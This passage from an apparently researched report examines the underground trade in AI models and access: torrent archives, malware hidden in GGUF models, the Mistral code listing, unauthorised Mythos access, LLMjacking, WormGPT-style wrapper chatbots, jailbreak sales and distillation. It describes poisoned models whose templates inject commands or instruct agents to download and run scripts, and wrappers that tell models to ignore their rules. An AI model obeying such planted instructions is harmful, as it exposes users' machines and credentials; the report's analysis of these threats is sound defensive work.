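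If the site closed, somebody could rebuild the network from a saved copy of the catalogue, because it includes the description of each file's pieces that a new tracker would need to reconnect the same seeders. The catalogue also preserves a record of what Hugging Face once hosted, which the Mage-Flow copy lacks.

The archive's rules exclude stolen models, so a leak like NovelAI's would have to be distributed some other way. Uploads must exactly match a public Hugging Face page and carry one of three open licences. The archive's operators plan to preserve models that people already have the right to copy, but they are anonymous, so nobody can hold them to this.

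Pirate Face is a larger project that has no membership requirement and makes bolder promises. Its *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises models "that can never be taken down" and lists more than 669,000 as eligible. A model is eligible if its licence permits copying, whether or not anyone has saved a copy. The real models on the site's front page had between one and nine seeders, and the largest, a 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model, had one. An illustration on the site shows a model with 1,240 seeders.

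A few seeders are enough while Hugging Face still has the original, because torrent users can also download from there. Once the original disappears, the torrent depends on its seeders. If each seeder independently has a 50% chance of giving up within a year, a model with one seeder has a 50% chance of being lost in that time, while a model with seven has a less than 1% chance (0.5⁷). Real seeders don't act independently, however. A legal threat could scare off all seven in the same week, and a publicised deletion could bring in hundreds of new ones, as the Civitai ban did.

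Users of these sites already know about the problem. llama.garden, another listing, has a button for reporting that a model has no seeders left. The biggest models are probably the most at risk, since few people will give up 765 gigabytes of disk space for a file their computer can't run. Small models are also what most people want. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries had between three and eight billion weights, which take up at most four gigabytes at 4 bits each.

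### Malware in copies from strangers

People who get a model from a stranger have to trust that it is safe. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a researcher's November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model pages on Hugging Face for hidden malware. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. The accounts had advertised all five as uncensored.

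ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how the attacks worked. In two of the models, the attacker had added a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models doesn't read. The models behaved normally until 26 November, when the attacker changed the template, a short script inside the file that prepares each prompt, so that every answer began with a line of code. A user who pasted that line into Windows would start the hidden program, which could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, target cryptocurrency wallets and mine cryptocurrency on the computer. The other three models targeted AI agents with permission to run commands, and instructed them to download and run a script.

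The title of Düzgün's report calls the downloaders victims, but nobody knows how many computers the malware infected. Loading the models did no harm by itself. Anyone who downloaded the first two models before 26 November got the hidden program without the instruction that would start it, and later users had to paste that instruction themselves.

The same attacker had set up twelve empty pages named after models expected soon, which suggests the attacker was targeting people in a hurry. Someone looking for a model that its developer has just deleted would be in much the same position, with no official page to compare the copy against.

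Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, two days after Düzgün's report. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an identical copy of one of the malicious files was still available that day from Ollama, another popular source of models, where it showed 173 downloads.

Five is about one for every 650,000 models on Hugging Face, and fewer than one for every 1,300 uncensored models tagged there in July. But the scan looked for suspicious templates and data added after the weights, so it wouldn't have detected a model trained to misbehave.

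Malware is also found outside uncensored models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (7 May 2026) exposed a fake version of a tool that OpenAI had published. The fake's page copied OpenAI's almost word for word and showed more than 200,000 downloads, about 80 times the November total, before Hugging Face removed it. OpenAI's trusted name seems to have attracted the extra downloads.

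Checking fingerprints would have exposed the fake OpenAI tool, because its files could be compared with OpenAI's real ones. It wouldn't have helped with the malicious uncensored models, because they came straight from the attacker, and a match would only have confirmed that the files were unchanged.

### Private copies and models that vanished

The cases above are easy to study because copies survived in public. A model that vanished completely would leave little more than a dead link, and hardly anyone has looked for those. The one direct count comes from *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), a study of how people name and number their releases. The researchers found by accident that three models in their sample had become unreachable, then checked all the others. They found 95 dead pages, or 0.2% of the total.

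If the same share of the 3.27 million pages in Düzgün's scan disappeared, about 6,500 pages would be lost. This estimate is very rough, because some of the 95 may only have been renamed, and the check covered only the time between the researchers' two visits. Losses over several years could be much larger. The researchers also didn't search for copies elsewhere. A better study would record the fingerprints of a large random sample of models, wait a year or two, and then look for every missing file on other sites and in torrents. The Civitai count came close to this, but it covered only one kind of model, which many people were determined to save.

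Private copies are even harder to count. A company that downloaded Mage-Flow in July and put it on its own server would not appear in these figures, and neither would someone who bought a private copy. The public record can show that free copies were available, which would have made a sale difficult, but it can't rule out that somebody sold a copy to a buyer who didn't know where to find a free one.

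The evidence on what people do with the copies isn't much better. A download count includes downloads by automated tests and by people who never open the file. 10a Labs looked at software instead and found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed a quarter of these as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The projects averaged about seven stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to work they like, so most probably had few users. The figures don't show whether anyone used the software to commit a crime.

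The losses are much clearer for hosted models. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 published papers on language technology and found that 20,575 relied on a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, at least one of the closed models used in 7,067 of those papers, about a third, had been shut down. For 1,348 papers, all of them had been shut down, so nobody could repeat the closed-model part of the work through an official service.

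These researchers would have had a legitimate use for a copy, but as users of hosted models they never had one to save.

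## Thefts and attempted sales at AI companies

A closed model can leak only if someone takes it from the developer or a company the developer trusts with it. Thieves have taken code, designs, logins and business records from AI companies, and a few have tried to sell what they took. The best documented attempt involved Mistral, the French company whose older model had already leaked through a customer in 2024.

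### The Mistral listing

On 11 May 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP hid malicious code in TanStack, a free set of tools for building websites. The code stole passwords and keys from developers who installed it, and the attackers used these to infect more packages. One of the affected machines belonged to a Mistral developer. According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), an automated worm then published tampered versions of the software that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. They were available for about three hours.

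Within days the group was advertising Mistral's internal code on a criminal forum. It claimed to have about 450 repositories (project folders of code), totaling five gigabytes, for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* gives the asking price as no more than $25,000, which the group said was negotiable. The group promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to give everything away if nobody bought it within a week.

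These terms suit a ransom better than a sale. Anyone who only wanted to read the code could wait a week and get it for free. Only Mistral, or a buyer who needed the code to stay private, had a reason to pay before the deadline. Such a buyer would have had to trust the seller's promise to sell it only once.

The group also offered very little proof. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, written a few hours after the post went up, found 24 file names but no samples to download. The group told buyers to verify its identity through its earlier attacks and forum posts. The file names looked like those of a real AI company's projects, but someone who knew the business could have invented them.

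Mistral said that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but that the affected data wasn't part of its core repositories. It also said that they hadn't reached its hosted services, user data or research environments. It did not confirm that the 450 repositories were genuine. Its advisory, which doesn't mention the sale, traces the incident to one developer's device and records the investigation as closed on 14 May. The attackers probably took something, but outsiders can't tell how much of the advertised archive was real.

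The five-gigabyte archive can't have included a very large model. Even at 4 bits per weight, it could hold only ten billion weights, about a hundredth of the number in Kimi K2.

### Why the price was so low

The group was asking $25,000 for 450 repositories, or about $56 each. Investors had put €1.3 billion into Mistral the previous September at a valuation of €12 billion, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). That investment was more than 50,000 times the asking price.

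But a company's funding also pays for computers, salespeople and much else, so it overstates what the code cost. If each repository instead took one engineer a month to write, at $10,000 a month, replacing all 450 would cost $4.5 million, or 180 times the asking price. The month is a guess, and some of the repositories may have been a day's work or copies of free software. Even if the guess is ten times too high, the asking price was about a twentieth of the replacement cost.

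The low price makes sense because a company with the engineers and computers to use training code can write its own, and would be taking a serious legal risk by buying stolen code to save time. Leading AI companies also release some code for free, occasionally by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, when someone uploaded the original files along with the finished product (Fortune, 2026). OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) puts the leak at 500,000 lines. Competitors could read the code for free, though it wouldn't have taught anyone how to train a model.

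TeamPCP's next big listing, about a week later, gives a rough check on the figure. The group offered GitHub's internal code, some 4,000 repositories, at a starting price of $50,000. MyBroadband's *Github hacked, bidding war for source code at R1.6 million* (2026) reports that the group then claimed to have received an offer of $95,000. This listing was more believable than the Mistral one because the group offered samples and GitHub said the claims were "directionally consistent" with its own investigation, which put the number of repositories closer to 3,800.

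If the offer was real, someone was willing to pay $25 per repository for code that runs a site with over 150 million registered developers. But the seller is the only source for the offer, and a seller who wants higher bids has an incentive to claim one, so it is no better as evidence than an asking price.

### What became of the Mistral files

No buyer for the Mistral files has come forward, and it isn't clear whether the group carried out its threat to release them. On 17 September someone again advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). Five days later, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) noted that the code on sale looked a lot like the material from May.

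Old files would explain how the September seller had something to offer without a new break-in. The seller might have been offering files that nobody bought in May, charging for files that others had shared for free, or reselling files that a first buyer had paid for. If there was a first buyer, the exclusivity they were promised lasted about four months.

Police in Western Australia had already arrested two alleged members of the group, men aged 21 and 23, on 26 August. According to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*, police allege that the hacking involved more than 1,000 potentially compromised organisations, more than 500,000 stolen credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. ThePrint reports that US prosecutors have also indicted one of the men. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

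Austin Larsen, a threat analyst at Google, estimates that the group made only a few tens of thousands of dollars by using stolen credentials to extort companies, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). The victims' clean-up costs run to hundreds of millions.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with one of the charges against the 21-year-old. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* describes the charge as dealing with proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more. The charge may cover money from other sources, and Larsen's figure may leave out sales of code. Neither figure links any payment to Mistral's files. If the case goes to trial, bank records and messages could show whether anyone paid for them.

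Mon Guide Finance also describes how the group's business partnerships failed. To make more money from its stolen data, TeamPCP let other gangs use it in return for a share of the ransoms. One gang carried out its own extortions and publicly broke with TeamPCP after keeping all the money, which TeamPCP could not realistically sue to recover.

The group had also unknowingly admitted an analyst from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. From March the analyst was one of about a dozen people in the group's internal chat and could see the server where it kept stolen credentials. Google warned the companies that had issued the credentials so that they could cancel them, and then notified the victims. Investigators identified one suspect partly through backups of stolen data in online storage linked to his email address. In its GitHub listing, the group had promised to shred its own copy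 after the sale, but a buyer would have been unwise to rely on that promise.

### Checking a listing that nobody has confirmed

Mistral and GitHub acknowledged break-ins, but often the only information comes from the seller, as with an "OpenAI dataset" that someone advertised on the dark web. Black & White Path's *Dark Web Claim of a 62 GB OpenAI Data Leak* lists the advertised contents as chat logs, internal messages and support tickets, database files, contractors' personal details and a file of live API keys. The seller didn't claim to have any model weights.

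A security analyst who examined the claim started with the file sizes. The key file was supposedly eight megabytes of plain text, which at 50 to 160 characters a key would hold roughly 50,000 to 160,000 working keys. A well-run company doesn't store its customers' keys in readable form. The analyst suspected that the seller had repackaged data from older breaches at other companies or had made it up.

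Repackaged data is harder to spot than invented data, because the records can be genuine. A sample with real names and messages doesn't prove that the data is new or that it came from OpenAI. An investigator can test for repackaging by comparing the sample with earlier leaks and looking for references to later events. Confirmation from the victim is stronger evidence, especially if the company adds a detail of its own, as GitHub did with its count of repositories. A denial is weaker evidence, because the company may be embarrassed or may not have finished looking.

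The seller of the supposed OpenAI leak gave its size as about 14.6 gigabytes compressed and 62 uncompressed, but some news coverage reported 146 gigabytes, apparently because a decimal point was dropped.

### Mythos Preview: access without the weights

In April 2026 a handful of people used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, though they did not obtain its weights. Anthropic had approved about 40 companies to use the model. The unauthorised users belonged to a private chat group and gained access on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

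One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past practices, which a breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, had exposed. Mon Guide Finance lists Mercor among the companies that TeamPCP's attacks reached, so the same series of attacks that led to the Mistral listing may have helped the group find Mythos. Gizmodo adds that the group used bots to search GitHub, along with ordinary tools that security researchers use.

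The evidence of unauthorized access to Claude Mythos is fairly good. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

The group doesn't seem to have asked anyone for money. Its source told Bloomberg that members wanted to play with new models and had not used Mythos for hacking, but nobody has independently confirmed this. They could have rented out their access, but that would have made them easier to catch. They had used the model regularly since its release and still had access when the story broke. Anthropic could end that access once it knew which login to close.

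David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, called the breach nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. That is a plausible guess. A state has more skill and more reason to try than a group of hobbyists, but it may not have someone who works for the right contractor.

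### Insiders

In January 2026, a US federal court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than 2,000 confidential documents on the chips, networking equipment and management software that Google uses to train and run large models, according to *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* (Underhill, 2026). The material could have helped someone build the computers for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but it was not itself a model.

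Prosecutors said Ding copied text into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account on Google's cloud service. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work while he was in China. By mid-2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai.

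Ding's conviction is much stronger evidence than any forum post, but it doesn't reveal a price for the files. He expected to benefit through a senior job, his own company and a government-sponsored talent programme he had applied to. An insider with prospects like these doesn't need to advertise the files and may never set a price for them.

The other recent insider case has not been proven. On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported that month in *OpenAI employee arrested...* that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. No buyer is publicly known.

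### Break-ins through suppliers

Anthropic had another intrusion in October, this time by Cathedral, a security start-up looking for weaknesses. Cathedral said its AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026), eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude.

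Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Cathedral wasn't offering the data for sale, but a criminal with the same access could have tried to sell the customer details or threatened to publish the messages.

Attackers reached models at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. Lazzaroni (2026) gives the timeline in *Notion AI*. On 6 October Fireworks detected that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Three days later it said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to models, datasets or conversations. On 24 October attackers reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. On 9 November Fireworks acknowledged that the incident was much wider than it had first said, and that the exposed material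 included customers' billing details, datasets and AI models.

The October statement may have been accurate when Fireworks made it, because the second intrusion came later. Fireworks hasn't fully explained which intrusion exposed what. The exposure also doesn't prove that the attackers copied any models, or that the models were worth stealing. A host like Fireworks may run free open-weight models, private versions that customers have fine-tuned, or both.

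Fireworks' customers were slow to learn what had happened to their data. On 2 November Fireworks told the software company Notion that the attackers had seen only artificial test data. By 8 November it had confirmed that the attackers could also have reached another dataset, in which Notion found real users' conversations with its AI assistant.

### Whether anyone has sold a frontier model

None of these cases includes a confirmed sale of a frontier model's weights, and the reporting on them doesn't point to one elsewhere. People have listed code and internal data for sale, and the Mythos group had a login. Weight files are also much larger than what thieves usually take. Police say TeamPCP took at least 300 gigabytes in total from its victims, and a model with a trillion weights takes up more than 300 gigabytes even when compressed. Developers can make it hard to transfer that much data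 unnoticed.

The lack of a known sale is decent evidence against an open trade in frontier weights, but almost no evidence about private deals. Suppose, for illustration, that we start by giving each kind of sale a 20% chance. If a seller had advertised on criminal forums, there might be a 90% chance that the public would have heard by now, since journalists wrote up the Mistral listing within hours. Hearing nothing then lowers the estimate from 20% to about 2%. For a secret deal with a government, the chance of hearing might be only 10%, so hearing nothing lowers the estimate to about 18%.

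A state that steals model weights for its own use has no reason to advertise them, and if its own hackers carry out the theft, there may be no seller. Rivals that train on a hosted model's answers don't need the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of extracting Claude's capabilities this way, through large networks of accounts.

A company may not know that its files are being stolen. Ding copied Google's files for almost a year. If a company does find out, it may prefer to keep quiet unless an incident-reporting law requires disclosure. Even when a prosecution succeeds, the facts come out late. Ding was convicted three years and eight months after he began copying. At that pace, a theft of model weights in late 2026 would reach a verdict in mid-2030.

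## Underground listings for stolen access and uncensored chatbots

No sale of a frontier model's weights is publicly known, but people advertise cheap access to these models every day. Most listings offer either stolen access to a hosted model or a subscription to a "hacking chatbot" that supposedly answers anything. Researchers know far more about this trade than about stolen weights, although much of their information comes from companies that sell protection against it.

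### How researchers observe the trade

Many researchers start by reading the forums. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from crime forums and chat channels. They picked out 97,895 threads that mentioned AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 closely. They later extended the collection to July 2026.

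Posts show what people ask for, boast about and complain of. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and buyers who have found something that works have reason to keep quiet. Professional gangs and intelligence services mostly do their business elsewhere. The choice of threads also matters. Hughes and colleagues used an AI model to pick out the threads about coding and hacking with AI, which made up under 3% of the total. They warn that reading only those threads would give a wholly misleading idea of what the forums discuss.

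A test purchase can show whether the goods exist. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) went through 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums for *Malla*, a study presented at the USENIX Security conference, and found 14 hacking chatbots for sale. They bought seven and got two as free samples. Three sellers took the money and sent nothing, and another became suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do, and refused to sell. The sample of products obtained therefore excludes sellers who screen out curious customers. Those sellers could be the most competent, or the ones with the most to hide.

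Sellers' own records are the best source on how many customers they have, but researchers see those records only when a seller exposes them by mistake. A seller who makes that mistake may not be typical, and a leak covers one business at one moment.

Security companies also learn from victims, who tend to call for help when the bill is very large. Some companies set up decoys. Symantec ran a server that looked like an unprotected AI model and logged more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most were scans, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for exposed files. Such a decoy counts attempts to get in but can't show whether anyone would have resold the access.

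Nearly all these companies sell something that their findings make more attractive. Okta, which sells login security, recommends one of its own products in an article on stolen accounts, and Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, lists half a dozen of the company's products in another. Hughes and colleagues argue that such firms have a clear incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. That doesn't make the figures false, and the firms see break-ins that no academic can, but their examples probably overrepresent the steepest discounts and the biggest bills. The academics may have the opposite bias, since they set out to challenge what they regard as hype.

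### What stolen access costs

In September 2026 John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that hijacking of AI access had increased markedly that year. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, says that Google's researchers had found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on dark-web markets at discounts of up to 97%. For comparison, the top ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month. At 97% off, a $200 plan would cost

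$200 × (1 − 0.97) = $6 a month.

That is an asking price, the lowest that Google found, and it may not have been for a $200 plan. Other figures are higher. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) gives discounts of 70% to 90%, which would bring a $200 plan down to between $20 and $60. Google's next report, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2 November 2026), describes a reseller that charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited access to leading models, according to *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026).

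Developers look for misuse and close the accounts they catch, so a $6 login might last a month or an afternoon. Some sellers therefore guarantee to replace a banned login at no extra charge. In *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, 龙 argues that these guarantees make the trade steadier. They also reduce the market-for-lemons problem, because a buyer can judge the service by whether it still works next week. A seller who offers a guarantee must expect bans and have, or claim to have, plenty of spare accounts.

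The prices are low because someone else pays for the computing. In one case that Google investigated, an attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and Google estimated that the reseller had run up nearly $1 million in charges for the victim. If both figures cover the same requests, each request cost about $2, so 30 requests would cost as much as a $60 monthly subscription. The reseller would need to sell more than 16,000 of those subscriptions to take in as much as this victim lost, so victims' bills are a poor guide to what sellers earn.

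They are not a good guide to the number of victims either. Unit 42 in August, Okta in September and Google in November each described a bill of nearly $1 million without naming the victim, so these could be three companies or one. Smaller losses are probably more common. Kirk mentions a software architect who received a bill for $25,000. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some of the companies in Google's investigations lost more than $100,000 in a day. They were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, from the security firm Sysdig, describes a 2024 estimate that an attacker using the best models of the day could cost a victim that much.

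Hultquist also said that some criminal gangs and state-backed groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there, much as earlier intruders installed programs to mine cryptocurrency. This could also help anyone who wants to rent out a stolen model, because computers are the main expense and a hijacked server is free until its owner notices. Hultquist expects companies that have just adopted AI to be slow to notice, because they expect their computing use to jump. But a model with a trillion weights would need most or all of an eight-chip server, which is harder to overlook than a mining program.

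### Where the accounts come from

Kirk describes two main sources, the takeover of real accounts and mass sign-ups for free or discounted ones. In a takeover, malware on someone's computer copies their keys and their session tokens, the data that keeps them logged in. With a valid token, a thief doesn't need the password or the code sent to the owner's phone.

Okta examined one batch of stolen data that appeared on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, but only dozens of valid keys. Keys are probably worth more to a big reseller because programs can use them directly and many have no spending limit.

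Thieves also find keys that programmers have left in public code, or steal them by tampering with free software that programmers install, as TeamPCP did in the attack that reached Mistral. Unit 42 thinks the credentials from such attacks could supply resellers for years. In some cases it investigated, a reseller was using a key within minutes of someone exposing it by mistake.

Resellers use mass sign-ups to exploit the credits that AI and cloud companies give new customers. Google, for example, offers AI start-ups up to $350,000. The resellers use bots to open accounts under invented names, then pool the credits and pass their customers' requests through the accounts. In one month, Okta logged more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for free trials at one AI video company, all from 251 internet addresses, or about 14 attempts a day from each address.

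One reseller that relied on free credits misconfigured its website and revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. When resellers use free credits, the company that gave them away bears the cost. No customer gets a surprise bill, so it may take longer for anyone to complain.

### What buyers of cheap access receive

Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts on the forums, partly because many members kept hitting the usage limits on their own accounts. They also saw a notable increase in scams in the first half of 2026, mostly by people pretending to resell access to Claude.

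Even with a working login or key, a buyer may not get the model they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to closed models through the reseller's own credentials, get around regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where developers restrict access, such as China.

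They then tested 24 combinations of reseller and model, using three of the 17 resellers. To check a model's identity, they sent it questions that different models tend to answer differently, and compared its answers with those from the official service. Eleven of the 24 failed this check, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official ones. On a test of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

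This kind of fingerprint gives a probability rather than proof, and an unreliable connection can make a reseller's results worse even when it uses the right model. Zhang and colleagues don't extend the results to the other 14 services. But the customers were scientists with good reason to care which model they were using, and peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. If these buyers didn't notice, someone who wants help with homework or a phishing email probably won't either.

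Buyers would also have trouble getting their money back. Anonymous operators ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the researchers published.

### WormGPT and its successors

The best-known hacking chatbot, WormGPT, appeared in June 2023. It ran on an open model from the research group EleutherAI and soon drew heavy press coverage. The journalist Brian Krebs identified WormGPT's creator before it shut down, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

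WormGPT cost €109 a month. Its revenue is unusually well documented because customers paid in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record. Lin, Liao and colleagues identified two of its payment addresses, which had received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Nearly all of this came from 27 Bitcoin payments averaging about $990, so some buyers must have paid for much more than a month.

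This is better evidence than a listing, though weaker than a payment proved in court, because the researchers had to infer what each payment was for. It also doesn't show that the customers got anything. WormGPT was one of three services that took the researchers' money and never gave them access, and forum members reported the same experience. Some of the $28,325 may therefore have come from customers who received nothing.

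The study's figure of 212 malicious services can make the market look larger than it is, because only 14 were for sale. The other 198 were chatbots that anyone could use on two public sites for sharing AI applications. The paid ones cost up to $199 a month, and one seller advertised his as better and much cheaper than WormGPT. Sellers can be expected to undercut each other when they can build the same product from the same parts. At least four of the paid chatbots passed their customers' questions to OpenAI's models.

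Two of the paid services were good at writing malicious code that compiled and that common virus scanners missed. But by March 2024 only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked, while 24 of the 25 listings they had found were still up. Counting advertisements therefore overstates the number of working services.

New products kept using the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two and found that both were wrappers, programs that pass a customer's question to an existing model along with hidden instructions to ignore its rules. One used Grok, xAI's hosted model, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Such chatbots typically cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, according to The Record, and some sellers ask €5,000 for a private installation.

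How long such a business can last depends heavily on which model it uses. xAI can look for the hidden instructions in its traffic and cancel the keys of whoever sends them, although the seller can then open another account. Mistral can't do this, because a seller can run Mixtral on any suitable computer.

### A leaked service with 200 paying customers

In the most recent look inside one of these businesses, the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg analysed the leaked source code of a service that claimed to offer unrestricted AI for hacking. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that more than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 of them, roughly 5%, had bought access.

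Prices in this market ran from $60 to $700. If each of the 200 customers paid once, and paid a price in that range, the service took in between

200 × $60 = $12,000 and 200 × $700 = $140,000.

The range is wide because the article gives prices for the whole market, not for the leaked service. Repeat payments would raise the total. The lower figure is less than half of what WormGPT's two addresses received in under two months.

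The customers were paying for an ordinary open-weight model from Mistral with hidden instructions to act as an AI without restrictions. It answered their questions using publicly available articles on computer security. The advertisements also listed automatic network scanning and viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection, but neither feature existed.

Like other security companies, Positive Technologies has a commercial interest in alarming findings, so this reassuring one is easier to believe. It also fits the evidence from forums, where Hughes and colleagues found many people asking for free access to such chatbots but no significant evidence that anyone had used them successfully to learn hacking or build working tools. When the people behind one much-publicised chatbot closed it, they said it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results with a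 well-known trick. Interest has been falling since early 2024.

It is a little surprising that anybody pays, since Hugging Face has thousands of uncensored models for free. Some buyers probably don't know about them, or don't have a computer that can run a good one. Others may believe the advertisements. The 5% of the 4,000 who paid may have been the least informed.

### Jailbreak prompts

Some sellers offer only jailbreaks, which are prompts or series of prompts that get someone else's model to ignore its restrictions. *Flash Report*, compiled by the security company ZeroFox in June 2026, cites a forum member who said sellers were offering low-cost jailbreaks through Telegram. Another person claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model but listed no prices.

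Jailbreaks are even easier to copy than weights, since a buyer can forward one in a message, but they expire. Hughes and colleagues report that from late 2024 forum members had trouble finding any that worked on mainstream chatbots, and that most stopped working within a week or a few days. The developer can fix the weakness for everyone at once, which makes a jailbreak more like an exploit than a copy of a model. A jailbreak for an open-weight model keeps working on every old copy, but a buyer could just download a version that no longer refuses.

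Jailbreaks are hard to sell for much because they soon stop working and are easy to pass on, and many people share them for free. ZeroFox observed one forum member who claimed to have bypassed the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 a day after its release, and who posted the complete jailbreak with instructions.

### Bulk access for training rival models

Other customers want millions of answers for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. US developers generally forbid this when the resulting model would compete with theirs. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distillation on an industrial scale. The US agencies said the companies had been extracting data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's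 knowledge.

The agencies say the companies got around regional restrictions partly through "transfer stations", intermediaries that forward requests to the real model and hide who sent them. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* adds that transfer stations charge a fraction of the official price, and that many of the accounts had similar registration and payment details.

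The developers had made similar accusations earlier in the year. Just Security reports that in February Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A busy programmer could reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account in a few weeks, so a single account might not stand out. If all 24,000 had been $200 monthly plans, they would have cost $4.8 million a month at full price, or $480,000 at a 90% discount. The accounts were probably of several kinds and not all active at once, so these sums are only a rough guide to how much a large customer could save.

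According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax's distillation campaign was still collecting answers from one Anthropic model when Anthropic released a newer one. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model. A company that can switch this quickly has little reason to pay for stolen weights of an older model.

The developers are accusing their competitors, and the agencies work for a government that is competing with China over AI. The agencies may also have relied on the developers' data, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. But there is little doubt that the resale network exists, because Zhang and colleagues found similar services through academic code and Unit 42 traced stolen keys to them. Closing accounts hasn't shut the network down. According to ASIS International, a US House committee found in 2026 that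 Chinese users and firms had kept their access through resellers and intermediaries abroad after American developers tightened their controls.

The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If developers do this, an ordinary customer of the same transfer station could get altered answers too, and couldn't tell whether the developer or the reseller had altered them.

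### Who buys, and how anonymous they are

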